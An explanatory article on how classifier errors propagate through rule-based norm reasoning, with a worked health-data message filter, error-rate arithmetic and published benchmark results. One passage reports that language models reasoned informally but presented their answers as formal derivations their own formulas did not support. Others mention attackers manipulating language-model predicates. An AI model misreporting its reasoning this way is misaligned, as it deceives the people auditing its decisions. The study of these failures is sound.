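# How classifier errors spread through chains of rule-based norm reasoning

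## Norms as rules, predicates as classifier outputs, and a worked rule set

Rule-based norm reasoning determines what is forbidden, permitted or required by applying written rules to the facts of a case. A program can apply the rules exactly, but getting the facts is harder. When a case arrives as text, an image or a sensor reading, a neural network usually has to identify which facts hold, and it sometimes gets one wrong.

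In Athens, where eight AI traffic cameras have been running since January 2026, a camera caught a driver with his hand at his ear, and the system classified the gesture as phone use. He received an electronic notice with a penalty of 350 euros, according to Interia Motoryzacja's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*. He objected that he never uses a phone at the wheel and asked the traffic police for the photograph, which showed him scratching his ear. The police never confirmed the fine, according to Newsbomb's *Έξυπνες κάμερες με χαμηλό... IQ*. The rule against using a phone at the wheel was fine, and so was the step from "he is using a phone while driving" to "he has committed an offence", but one false fact was enough to reverse the verdict.

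### Facts, rules and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic is one of several formalisms for rules of this kind, and it has a built-in way to handle exceptions. It is "deontic" because it deals with obligation and permission, and "defeasible" because a stronger reason can overturn a conclusion. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation, which states which of two conflicting rules wins. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) defines the facts as "indisputable statements". A classifier's output enters the theory as a fact, even though it is plainly disputable.

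Each rule has an antecedent and a conclusion. The antecedent is made of one or more predicates, which are yes-or-no properties such as "the recipient is external". When the antecedent holds, the conclusion of a strict rule always follows, while the conclusion of a defeasible rule follows unless a stronger rule or an exception blocks it. The logic also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one.

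Rules can also be regulative or constitutive. Regulative rules make an act obligatory, forbidden or permitted, while constitutive rules define what counts as what. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a traffic light to show why a program needs both. One rule forbids drivers to proceed at a red light, and another permits them to turn right at a red light if it is safe. A human reader recognises the permission as an exception to the prohibition, but a program needs a constitutive rule stating that turning right counts as proceeding. "Safe" also needs a definition. For example, moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe, in which case whether a turn is permitted depends on a distance sensor's reading. Neufeld treats a prohibition as an obligation not to do the act, so the logic doesn't have to handle prohibitions separately.

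To reach a verdict, the reasoner checks which rules apply. A rule is applicable once the reasoner has proved every predicate in its antecedent, and it drops out once the reasoner has refuted at least one. A defeasible conclusion then holds if some applicable rule supports it and every rule for the opposite has either dropped out or lost to a stronger applicable rule on the conclusion's side. (The opposite must also not follow from strict rules alone.)

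Di Florio and colleagues give an example about credit. The law forbids credit activity by default. A licence lifts the prohibition, a ban restores it, and insolvency leads to a ban. If the only fact is that a person holds a licence, the activity is permitted. If she is also insolvent, a ban follows and outranks the licence, so the activity is forbidden. If a language model took the insolvency from a court notice about someone else with the same name, the mistake would pass through two rules, neither of which includes a check that would catch it.

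The same paper calls an explanation stable if no additional fact could undo it. The prohibition based on the insolvency is stable, but the permission based on the licence is not, because learning of an insolvency would overturn it. Stability concerns only facts that are added later, so a stable verdict can still rest on a fact that was false from the start.

### Duties that arise from violations

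Norms often include contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise because another duty has been violated. Logicians have long found these awkward to formalize. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes the standard example: one ought not kill, but if one does kill, one ought to do it gently. A logic that handles this example badly either produces a contradiction or implies that killing gently is acceptable.

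*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) avoids the contradiction by not letting "obligatory" imply "true". If payment is obligatory and the customer has not paid, both statements hold, and together they amount to a violation. Further rules can then use both statements as conditions. In the paper's example, an invoice creates a duty to pay within seven days. A second rule creates a duty to pay 5% interest if the first duty exists and the customer has not met it. Because the second rule depends on the conclusion of the first, a mistake in the first conclusion carries over into the second.

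They also offer a compact notation that puts the whole sequence into a single rule. Under that rule, a customer who pays late but with the interest still complies with the contract. With separate rules, the first duty stays violated whatever happens afterwards, so they work better when someone needs to know that a violation took place, as in the example below.

### The rule set

Suppose an organisation that screens outgoing messages for medical data has five rules. In the notation, O means "it is obligatory that", ¬ means "not", s stands for "the data is sent", d for "this is personal health data" and n for "the data officer is notified".

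1. Health information (h) that identifies a person (i) counts as personal health data. This is strict and constitutive: h, i → d.
2. Sending such data to an external recipient (x) is forbidden. This is defeasible and regulative: d, x ⇒ O¬s.
3. Consent (c) lifts the prohibition. This is a permission that outranks rule 2: c ⇒ permitted s.
4. Withdrawn consent (w) restores it. This outranks rule 3: d, x, w ⇒ O¬s.
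5. If data was sent although forbidden, the data officer must be notified. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation: s, O¬s ⇒ On.

Rule 4 repeats the conditions of rule 2 because, if its antecedent were w alone, a patient's withdrawal of consent would make it an offence to send anyone anything, even information unrelated to the patient.

All of this reduces to one formula. If any of h, i and x is false, rules 2 and 4 both drop out, and nothing forbids the sending. If all three are true, the verdict depends on c and w:

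| Consent (c) | Withdrawn (w) | What decides | Sending is |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | rule 2; rule 3 drops out | forbidden |
| false | true | rules 2 and 4; rule 3 drops out | forbidden |
| true | false | rule 3 beats rule 2; rule 4 drops out | not forbidden |
| true | true | rule 4 beats rule 3 | forbidden |

Only consent that still stands lets the message through. So, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

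**forbidden = h ∧ i ∧ x ∧ (¬c ∨ w)**

Five predicates allow 32 combinations of true and false, and the formula makes sending forbidden in three of them. The duty to notify the data officer holds exactly when "forbidden" and s are both true.

In the second row of the table, consent is withdrawn but was never given. This can't happen in reality, but a system whose classifiers check one document for consent and another for its withdrawal can easily report it. The formula therefore has to cover this case, and "forbidden" is the sensible result.

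The formula also treats a missing consent fact as no consent. Defeasible logic works this way, discarding a rule if an exhaustive search finds no proof of its antecedent. Other engines can treat missing facts differently. In FrameX, the rule language used for the examples in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a program can declare that a missing fact is unknown rather than false. In the worked example, each of the five predicates is in reality either true or false, and only the system's information about them is uncertain.

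### What the classifier returns

The reasoner needs to be given the predicates that hold. Neufeld uses a labelling function, which takes the current state of the world and lists the statements that are true in it. This is easy in a simulated game like the paper's Pac-Man variant, because the program can look up where the ghosts are. A mail filter can look up very little. It may find the recipient's domain in the address, but finding out whether the message identifies a patient requires reading it.

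Handschuh and colleagues call the usual arrangement "Model as Sensor", in which the model extracts proposed facts from the text and the rules determine what follows from them. Policy engines, which check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run, work similarly. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a rule blocks an action when all the predicates in its condition hold, and other rules may derive some of those predicates. In *Sapien* (2026), a predicate can be a yes-or-no question to a language model, such as whether an outgoing email faithfully summarises a given document.

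A predicate classifier is the neural network or language model that does this reading. It normally returns a score between 0 and 1 for the predicate being true. To convert the score to true or false, the designer picks a cut-off and treats every score at or above it as true. A score of 0.8 therefore counts as true with a cut-off of 0.5 but false with a cut-off of 0.85.

The system can then make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is treating a false predicate as true, as with the phone in Athens, and a false negative is treating a true predicate as false. Raising the cut-off can remove false positives and add false negatives, but it cannot do the reverse. How often a classifier makes each mistake should be measured on cases whose answers people already know.

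A language model that only answers yes or no has in effect applied the cutoff itself. One can also ask it for a confidence figure, which Handschuh and colleagues store but never treat as truth. They accept a proposed fact only with evidence that the program can check, such as a quote that appears verbatim in the document. This catches invented facts, but they acknowledge that a plausible wrong value can still pass every check. The quote rule, meant to filter out false positives, can also produce too many false negatives. With a small open model of 8 billion parameters, it rejected correct values, and extraction scored 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

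Which classifier errors cause harm depends on where the predicate appears in the rules. A false positive on h can stop a harmless message, while a false positive on c can release a forbidden one. *Sapien* limits the second danger by allowing its language-model predicates only to narrow what a policy permits. If an attacker causes the model to answer "true" wrongly, the fixed part of the policy still applies, such as a limit of one email to one named address. Consent in the rule set lacks this protection because its only function is to widen what is permitted.

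For one particular message, the screening system has these readings:

| Predicate | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| h | Does the message contain health information? | 0.9 |
| i | Does it identify a person? | 0.8 |
| x | Is the recipient external? | 0.95 |
| c | Did the person consent? | 0.3 |
| w | Has the person withdrawn consent? | 0.1 |

We know for certain from the mail log whether the data was sent, so s needs no score. The scores are the classifiers' raw outputs. We can safely read the 0.8 as "an 80% chance that the message identifies someone" only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are true.

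### Wrong facts, wrong rules, wrong inferences

A wrong verdict can come from a faulty rule as well as a misread fact, as traffic cameras in Athens show. in.gr's *Ο συνοδηγός που δεν φορούσε ζώνη, δεν... υπήρχε καν* (2026) gives figures from one traffic police unit, which had received about 13,000 recorded violations between early April and mid-May. Officers managed to check 5,500 and found 400 correct. They rejected about 1,300 because the footage did not support them: a scarf or a dark shirt had hidden the seat belt, a vaping device had passed for a phone, and in one case the passenger without a belt did not exist. They rejected about 3,800 more because the system had calculated average speeds between cameras, a method Greek law does not provide for. The measured speeds may have been accurate. The fault was in the rule, so better image recognition would not have made these fines valid.

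These figures need some caution because, according to Ekonomist's *AI kameralar emniyet kemeri takmadıkları için boş koltuklara para cezası verdi*, they were leaked rather than officially released. The ministry gives more favorable figures of 2,453 confirmed fines and only 52 successful objections out of 420, but the two counts measure different things. Drivers can object only to fines that officers have let through, so a low rate of successful objections is weak evidence of how often the cameras misread a scene. Ekonomist also describes cameras that treat a driver making way for an ambulance like any other offender. This may not be a failure of perception, since even a perfect camera would make the same mistake if the rules had no exception for ambulances.

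The remaining possibility is that the reasoner combines correct facts and rules wrongly. This is a real risk when a language model does the reasoning. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from rules, documents one case in which a model finds the relevant fact but applies an exception the wrong way round, and another in which an intermediate conclusion is never used in the rule that depends on it.

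Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, isolate this kind of error by giving the models both the full text of the rules and the facts as structured data. One test used an invented statute on spacecraft crews. Pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence, people of 60 and over are exempt, orbital missions cancel that exemption, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. Ten further attempts at each of the seven missed cases produced no correct answers, so taking a majority vote would not have helped. By April most of those failures had disappeared under the same model name, with no announced change, which is good for accuracy but a problem for anyone who has to certify the system.

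Their own engine, which executes the rules with a constraint solver, scored perfectly. They are a vendor, and the perfect score was almost guaranteed because the engine runs the same rules that define the right answers. They also explain that if someone formalises a rule wrongly, exact execution gives the same wrong answer every time. A wrong fact has the same effect. *VEPA* (2026), another policy system for AI agents, claims deterministic enforcement only after a language model has turned the interaction into a structured event, and that step can misread the interaction or be manipulated by an attacker's input.

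In the worked example, the five rules are correct as written and the reasoner is exact, so a wrong conclusion can only come from a wrong fact. If the classifier reports consent that nobody gave and reports no withdrawal, rule 3 permits the message, and the log will contain a valid proof that it was permitted.

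## Measuring how often the predicates are wrong

Comparing each of the five classifiers' answers with correct ones on real messages shows how good each classifier is. Checking only the final verdicts is less work but hides most of the errors. When the recipient is internal, the formula lets the message through regardless of the other four predicates, so a filter tested mainly on internal mail can look excellent even if its consent classifier is useless.

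### Labelling the cases

The tester draws a random sample from the system's traffic. For each message, a person answers the same five questions as the classifiers, without seeing the classifiers' answers or the eventual decision. Someone who labels consent from a file that already records the message as lawfully sent will tend to find consent in it. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they built test cases for *DEONTICBENCH* from US immigration appeals. The officials' written analysis gave away the outcome, so the researchers replaced it with a narrative of only the facts.

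The tester then calculates two rates for each predicate. The false positive rate is how often the classifier reports the predicate as true when it is false, and the false negative rate is how often it reports the predicate as false when it is true. If the classifier can decline to answer, the tester counts those cases separately, because otherwise the classifier could lower both rates by skipping difficult cases.

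It also helps to keep one row per message showing which predicates were wrong. Suppose the classifiers misread h and i in 40 each of the same 1,000 messages. If the errors were independent, both predicates would be wrong on one or two messages (1,000 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 1.6). If both are wrong on 25, the errors probably have a common cause, such as scanned attachments that the model can't read. Each predicate's error rate is 4% in both cases, but the conclusion's error rate will differ.

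People disagree about labels too. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked two annotators whether clauses from real non-disclosure agreements supported, contradicted or left open a given statement. The annotators agreed on 81% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.627. Most disputes were over whether a clause supported the statement or left it open, and a logician settled them.

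Predicate errors are hard to measure partly because someone must first decide what the question means. Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing dataset under a strict rule that counts a statement as supported only if it follows without unstated assumptions. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "left open". For example, one agreement covered information disclosed in any form, but under the strict rule this did not establish that spoken information was included, though most lawyers would presumably say it was.

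The labelling instructions also have to define consent, for example by specifying whether a patient who replies "fine by me" to a nurse's email has consented to having the file sent to an insurer. The classifier should use the same definition. It makes little sense to claim an error rate of 1% when the labellers disagree on one case in five.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose 5% of messages have the patient's consent, and the consent classifier errs 2% of the time in each direction. Out of 10,000 messages, it produces these results:

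| | Consent given | No consent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports consent | 490 | 190 | 680 |
| Classifier reports no consent | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right 98% of the time, yet 190 of the 680 consents it reports are false, which is about 28%. Messages without consent are so common that 2% of them come to a large number next to the few real consents. Reports of no consent, on the other hand, are almost always right (10 errors in 9,320). In general, if b is the share of cases where the predicate is true, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, then

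**share of positive reports that are false = (1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + b(1 − m))**

For this rule set, the 28% matters most, because wrongly finding consent can release a forbidden message. A program that always answered "no consent" would be right 95% of the time and would never release a message by mistake, but it would also block every message that patients had agreed to. The accuracy figures of 98% and 95% don't capture this trade-off between wrongly releasing messages and wrongly blocking them.

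The same classifier looks far better on a test set where half the messages have consent, because only 2% of the consents it reports are false. Benchmarks often balance their cases like this. In the immigration records that Dou and colleagues collected, officials had accepted 20.1% of the appeals, but the test set contains 121 accepted appeals and 121 dismissed ones. If a model erred 10% of the time in each direction, 10% of its predicted acceptances would be wrong on the balanced set, and about 31% at the original rate. Balanced sets are fine for comparing models, but they don't predict how many of a model's positive answers will be false in use.

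A single accuracy figure can also hide the fact that a classifier gives almost every input the same answer. On one contract task in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests, Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses. About half the correct answers were "yes", so it scored 53.9% on the half of the cases held back for the final test. If 95% of the correct answers had been "yes", the model would have scored around 95% by answering the same way.

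When they removed the worked examples from the prompt, its score on those held-back cases rose to 92.9%. So an error rate applies to a particular combination of model and prompt, and changing either one means measuring again.

### How many cases are enough

A tester who finds no errors in about 300 examples can claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting n cases in a row right would be 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. More generally, n error-free cases rule out error rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

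A single error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two errors raise it to 628. Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 difficult insurance cases, and both their engine and one configuration of GPT-5.4 got all 20 right. However, a perfect score on 20 cases is still compatible with an error rate of almost 14%.

The examples also have to be separate cases. Simpson and colleagues applied the same calculation in reverse to Claude Opus 4.6's 70 failed attempts at the spacecraft cases, and concluded that its chance of success was at most 4.19% per attempt. But the attempts covered only seven cases, so the bound doesn't apply to cases in general. For the same reason, running a classifier ten times on 30 messages isn't equivalent to testing it on 300 different messages.

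The rule applies separately to each direction of error. To claim a false negative rate below 1% for consent, the tester needs 300 messages that really have consent, which means labelling about 6,000 random messages at a base rate of 5%. Withdrawn consent is presumably rarer still. The tester can find extra positive cases faster by searching the patient register, as long as the base rate still comes from a random sample. However, registered consents may be more clearly worded than those in email threads, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

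Even an error rate of 1% may not be good enough. With errors of 1% in each direction and consent in 5% of cases, 16% of reported consents are still false. To get this below 5% while the classifier still misses 2% of real consents, the false positive rate has to be under about 0.27%. Demonstrating a rate that low requires testing the classifier on roughly 1,100 messages without consent and finding no false positives.

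### What language models get wrong

Published results can show what kinds of failure to look for, and whether a model is misreading facts or misapplying rules. They can't replace these measurements, because they come from other documents and questions.

Dou and colleagues sorted failures by cause. Their benchmark has 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. In one setting, a model gets the rules and a description of the case and translates both into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, which a solver then runs. For hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt, they compared the models' programs with reference programs. These are the shares of failures when the prompt contained no worked examples ("zero-shot"):

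| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Numerical error | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, amount owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
| Federal tax, yes or no | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
| Airline baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| State housing law | 93.5% | – | – | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | – | – | 22.7% |

The 52% in the first row is the share of persistent failures on federal tax calculations in which the model chose the right rule but entered a wrong fact, such as the taxpayer's filing status. It does not measure how often the model fails, so a model that failed once in a thousand cases could produce the same 52%. The row is also based on few cases, since the hard set has only 35 tasks of this type.

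The fact errors are still striking because the cases and questions were so short. The hard tax cases averaged 89 tokens, or word fragments, compared with more than 6,000 for the statute. The housing questions averaged 23 tokens and mostly ask what a state's law says, so they contain hardly any facts to misread. The table may also undercount fact errors, because a program that got both the rule and a fact wrong would count under "wrong rule".

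Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error more directly. Five models translated contract clauses and statements into logical formulas. Each model and the solver Z3 then separately drew a conclusion from that model's formulas. Z3 will give the right answer if the formulas are faithful to the text, so a wrong answer from Z3 points to a bad translation or to code that doesn't run properly. If the model and Z3 disagree, the model has not followed its own formulas.

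| Model | Accuracy when the model concludes | Accuracy when Z3 concludes | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The models outperformed the solver without being better at logic. The share of cases in which a model reported a result that Z3 did not derive from the formulas ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable code lowers Qwen's figure to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were reasoning informally and presenting the result as a formal derivation. The answers were often still right, but anyone relying on the log to justify a decision would find formulas that don't support the verdict.

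Here, too, the direction of the errors is more informative than the accuracy. When Claude answered directly, it judged a statement supported when the question was open in 20.3% of all cases. This fell to 3.9% when Claude wrote formulas and Z3 drew the conclusion. For DeepSeek, the same errors fell from 12.1% to 1.1%, but cases where it wrongly left a supported statement open rose from 9.8% to 21.5% of the total. That change might be an improvement for consent, where a false positive is the dangerous mistake, but it would be harmful for health information, because every missed h lets a message through.

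Simpson and colleagues separately tested whether models can apply nested exceptions to facts they already have. As in the spacecraft example, models failed some of these cases and the solver did not. When a prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from none to 20, and the score dropped from 61 of 68 to 44.

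The facts came as typed values, such as an age or a number of flight hours, so a test like this does not measure how well a system reads facts, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. The equivalent test of the message filter would give the reasoner the true values of h, i, x, c and w. A perfect score would then show only that the five rules execute properly.

Simpson and colleagues' LegalBench experiment does include the reading step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from the text and the engine applied the rules. Together they got 900 of 949 cases right (94.8%), while Sonnet alone got 871. The engine helped most on three tasks with multi-part rules, which the researchers had picked because they suited it. On six tasks drawn at random, where the rule is usually a single condition and nearly all the work is reading, the combination got 804 of 850 right and Sonnet alone got 796, a difference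 small enough to be chance. This is expected, because an exact reasoner removes reasoning errors but not reading errors.

If a language model also applies the rules, its errors in applying them need measuring too. *RuleWeaver* tested 11 models on 96 scenarios, each requiring five relevant rules from a pool of 200. The models correctly applied 34.6% of the rule elements that were exceptions. In one scenario, unpaid fees accrued interest unless there was a written agreement to hold off, and the file contained only an email promising to draft one. One model correctly identified that no agreement existed, but inferred that its absence stopped the interest.

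Answers earned 14.2% of the available points for following the chain of dependencies between rules and 21.0% for intermediate conclusions. In another scenario, a corrected disclosure removed the need to notify anyone, and two later rules depended on this. The model correctly concluded that no notification was needed but did not use that conclusion when it evaluated the later rules. The message filter would make the same kind of error if it established that a message contains personal health data but did not use this when checking whether the message may leave the organisation. Average scores fell from 68.1 out of 100 for chains of two steps to 31.2 for chains of four.

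These percentages overstate the models' reasoning errors. The models had to find the right rules among 200, and a rule they never cited counted as not applied. The testers also switched off reasoning modes wherever they could, and another language model did the grading. Even so, among answers that cited all five relevant rules, 74.9% had an error in connecting the steps.

### Checking facts before they reach the reasoner

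One response to unreliable facts is to check each of them before the reasoner may use it. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes facts and a gate checks that each has the right form and that the source supports it. The gate can also limit the model to a fixed list of predicates that excludes anything the rules are supposed to derive. In the message filter, the model could then propose h or i but not d, so it could not skip rule 1 and declare that a message contains personal health data, though it could still get h wrong. The system also compares separate readings of the text and gives no answer if they lead to different results.

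Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using a solver for the derivations. The gate helped by withholding doubtful answers. On contract questions, Li and colleagues kept the model's readings fixed and compared two tests, one requiring two readings to agree and the other also requiring a check against the source. With DeepSeek as the reader, the extra check removed a quarter of the wrong answers on which both readings had agreed, but the system answered fewer questions overall.

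They explain why repeated reading has a limit. Suppose that in a share β of cases the wording misleads the model, so that each reading is more likely than not to produce the same wrong answer. In all other cases, each reading is more likely right than wrong, and the slips are independent. If the system takes k readings and goes with the majority, its error rate lies between

**β(1 − e^(−2k(½ − σ)²))** and **β + e^(−2kδ²)**

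Here σ, which is below ½, is the highest probability that a reading avoids the shared mistake in a misleading case, and δ is how far the probability of a correct reading exceeds ½ in an ordinary case. As k grows, both exponential terms approach zero and the error rate approaches β. If 3% of messages contain wording that the model reliably mistakes for consent, the error rate will still be about 3% after a hundred readings. With only two readings, the bounds are too loose to show how much the second reading will help.

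The checker can also make the same mistakes as the reader, particularly when it too is a language model. Li and colleagues list this as a remaining source of error in their contract test. The tester can measure this by running the checker on the labelled messages and counting how many of the reader's mistakes it approves. The checker's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this because most of the facts it checks are correct, so a checker that approved everything would score well.

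## Calculating the error of a chain without exceptions

Once the tester knows how often each classifier is wrong, they can easily calculate how often the conclusion will be wrong. The calculation is simplest when no rule has an exception, so suppose for now that the message filter has only its first two rules. Sending is then forbidden exactly when the message contains health information (h), identifies a person (i) and goes to an external recipient (x). Also suppose that the classifiers have already turned their scores into true or false, and that each answer is wrong with probability e, whether the right answer is "true" or "false". In most of the examples, e is 2%.

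### Missed conclusions

The filter stops a forbidden message only if all three classifiers answer "true", and each does so with probability 0.98. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake on one predicate makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, all three are right with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941. The filter misses the other 5.9% of forbidden messages. For a conclusion that needs n true predicates,

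**chance of missing the conclusion = 1 − (1 − e)^n**

| Predicates needed | e = 1% | e = 2% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 33.2% | 64.2% |

If a prohibition has 20 conditions, each checked by a classifier that is right 98% of the time, it fails in a third of the cases where it should apply. Engineers use the same formula for a series system, which works only if every component works. *Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems* (2014) points out that such a system is less reliable than its worst component.

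Adding handwritten numbers is a good test of the formula because addition is an exact rule. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes a system that learns to add two handwritten numbers. If a network reads single digits with 99% accuracy, the formula predicts a correct sum for 96.1% of pairs of two-digit numbers and 74.0% of pairs of 15-digit numbers. The system's measured accuracy was close to these predictions.

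Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, use the formula for comparison on much longer sums. At 99.5% accuracy per digit, it predicts that 92.3% of sums will be correct with 16 digits, 27.7% with 256 and 0.6% with 1,024. Their software guarantees that the total agrees with the digits as read, but this doesn't help when a digit is misread.

Independence is plausible here because each digit is a separate picture. It is less plausible for several classifiers reading the same email.

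### Counting predicates, not steps

In the formula, n is the number of different predicates that classifiers supply. The number of rules doesn't affect the error rate, because an exact rule adds no error of its own. Suppose a lawyer splits rule 1 in two: health information is sensitive information, and sensitive information that identifies a person is personal health data. The chain now has three steps instead of two, but it depends on the same three readings and still misses 5.9% of forbidden messages.

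Multiplying error rates rule by rule can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose a prohibition requires two intermediate conclusions, "personal health data" (from h and i) and "medical disclosure" (from h and x), and the system misses each 4.0% of the time. Treating them as independent gives the prohibition a miss rate of 7.8%, but the correct figure is 5.9% because both use the same answer for h. This assumes that the program determines h once and stores the answer. If it queries a language model about h again for each rule, the answers can differ, and each is a separate chance of error.

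The number of steps matters when each step can fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the success rate as (1 − ε)^N for a model that reasons in N steps, each independently wrong with probability ε. If a language model both read the three facts and applied the two rules, with a 2% error rate at each of these five steps, it would miss 9.6% of forbidden messages.

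### False conclusions and alternative routes

A conjunction, which requires several predicates at once, makes missed conclusions more common but false ones rarer. To stop a harmless message, the filter has to misread every predicate that is false while correctly reading any that are true. With independent errors of 2%, the chances are:

| How many of h, i and x are false | Chance that the filter stops the message |
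|---|---|
| none (the message is forbidden) | 94.1% |
| one | 1.9% |
| two | 0.04% |
| three | 0.0008% |

Most false alarms are therefore near misses, such as an email about a named patient's diagnosis to a colleague in the same hospital. Suppose that out of 10,000 messages, 200 are forbidden, 1,800 are near misses with exactly one false predicate, and 8,000 have exactly two. The filter would let through about 12 forbidden messages and wrongly stop about 38 others, 35 of them near misses. It would err on 5.9% of the forbidden messages but only 0.4% of the rest, even though each classifier is equally likely to err in either direction.

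Alternative routes to a conclusion have the opposite effect. Suppose that instead of one classifier for health information, the filter has three rules that infer it from a diagnosis, a prescription or a laboratory result. If a message contains all three, the system overlooks the health information only if it misses all three, which happens about eight times in a million. If the message contains none, a single false positive makes the system wrongly infer health information, and the chance of at least one is 5.9%. If it contains exactly one, the system overlooks the health information 1.9% of the time, slightly less than 2% because a false positive on another route occasionally leads to the correct conclusion.

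Adding a condition to a prohibition lets more forbidden messages out, even if the condition is true of every one of them, because the classifier will sometimes fail to detect it. Adding another rule that leads to the same prohibition catches more forbidden messages but also stops more harmless ones.

### A limit that holds without independence

Ernest Adams, a logician, studied how much uncertainty a valid argument can pass from its premises to its conclusion. He defined the uncertainty of a statement, u, as the probability that it is false. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ together entail the conclusion C, then

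**u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)**

First, because the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that C is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. Second, adding up the premises' uncertainties counts each situation once for every premise that is false in it, so the sum is at least as large as the probability that at least one premise is false. The proof does not require the premises to be independent.

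*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates the second step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if two statements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7, so the uncertainty of the pair is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the theorem to Patrick Suppes. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (*Synthese*, 1975), cite proofs by Adams and by Suppes, and remark that probability theorists apparently knew the result well. They add a partial converse. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty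 equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum is greater than 1. The limit for such an argument therefore can't be lowered without further information.

When we apply the theorem to the filter, the three premises are that the readings of h, i and x are each correct, and the conclusion is that the verdict is correct. Exact rules applied to correct facts give a correct verdict, so the share of wrong verdicts is at most the sum of the three error rates, which is 6%.

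An auditor who looks only at messages the filter has stopped needs to know how often each predicate is false among those messages. If h is false in 3% of them, i in 5% and x in 1%, at most 9% of the stops are unjustified. The classifiers' overall error rates would be misleading here. The consent classifier, for example, had an error rate of 2%, but 28% of its reports of consent were false.

### The number of premises and the lottery paradox

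A conclusion that follows from two premises, each 99% certain, is at least 98% certain, because its uncertainty can't exceed the sum of theirs. With a hundred such premises, that sum reaches 100%, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum certainty falls to zero.

The lottery paradox shows that this can happen. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the statement "ticket 1 will not win" is 99.9999% certain, and so is the same statement about every other ticket. Together, the million statements entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Each statement has an uncertainty of one millionth, so their uncertainties add up to 1, and a certainly false conclusion is consistent with the theorem.

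In general, premises with an uncertainty of ε each can support a worthless conclusion once there are 1/ε of them. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) shows that it also takes 1/ε statements, each more than 1 − ε probable, to derive a contradiction. With 2% errors, the limit on the conclusion's error reaches 100% at 50 predicates. If the errors were independent, a conclusion that needed 50 true predicates would be missed 64% of the time. The lottery is worse because exactly one of its million statements has to be false, so its errors are far from independent.

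A designer therefore can't set one standard of reliability for facts and expect the conclusions to meet it. *Probabilistic consequence relations* (2024), building on Adams, shows that for any threshold short of certainty, a conclusion that needs several premises can fall below the threshold even when every premise meets it. This holds whenever the premises can all meet the threshold together.

### When errors coincide

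Suppose a conclusion needs ten predicates, all of them true, and the classifiers misread each one 2% of the time. Without knowing how the errors are related, the tester can say only that the chance of at least one error in a message lies between 2%, if all the errors fall on the same messages, and 20%, if no two do. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2021), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that limits of this kind are sharp for logically independent events, so only more information can narrow them. If the errors are independent, the chance is 18.3%, which is near the top of the range because rare, independent errors seldom fall on the same message.

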